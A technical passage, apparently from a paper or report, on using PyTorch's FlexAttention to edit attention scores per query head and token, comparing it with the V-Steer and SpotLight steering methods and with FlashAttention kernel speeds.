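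PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.flex_attention* (2024) specifies that `h` is the index of the *query* head, so the edit can affect one head even when four share a key. The function can also use `q_idx` to limit the edit to certain query tokens, which V-Steer cannot do. But the function receives only one score at a time. SpotLight, which keeps a target share of attention on the instructions, would need an extra pass to compute the row's total because its bias depends on the whole row.

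Dong and colleagues measured FlexAttention at 0.68 to 1.43 times the speed of FlashAttention-2, depending on the type of attention. FlashAttention has since become faster, and PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that the older version of FlexAttention reaches roughly 60% of FlashAttention-3's throughput. A new version built on FlashAttention-4 is 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the older one on compute-bound workloads. Reading a separate number for each key, as `steer` does, can still stall the new kernel. A direct comparison with V-Steer would have to time this kind of edit during decode, using the same heads and factors.

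FlexAttention lets a researcher change the attention pattern but does not return it. It can return the log-sum-exp, which the researcher can use to recover individual weights if the recomputed scores include the same bias.
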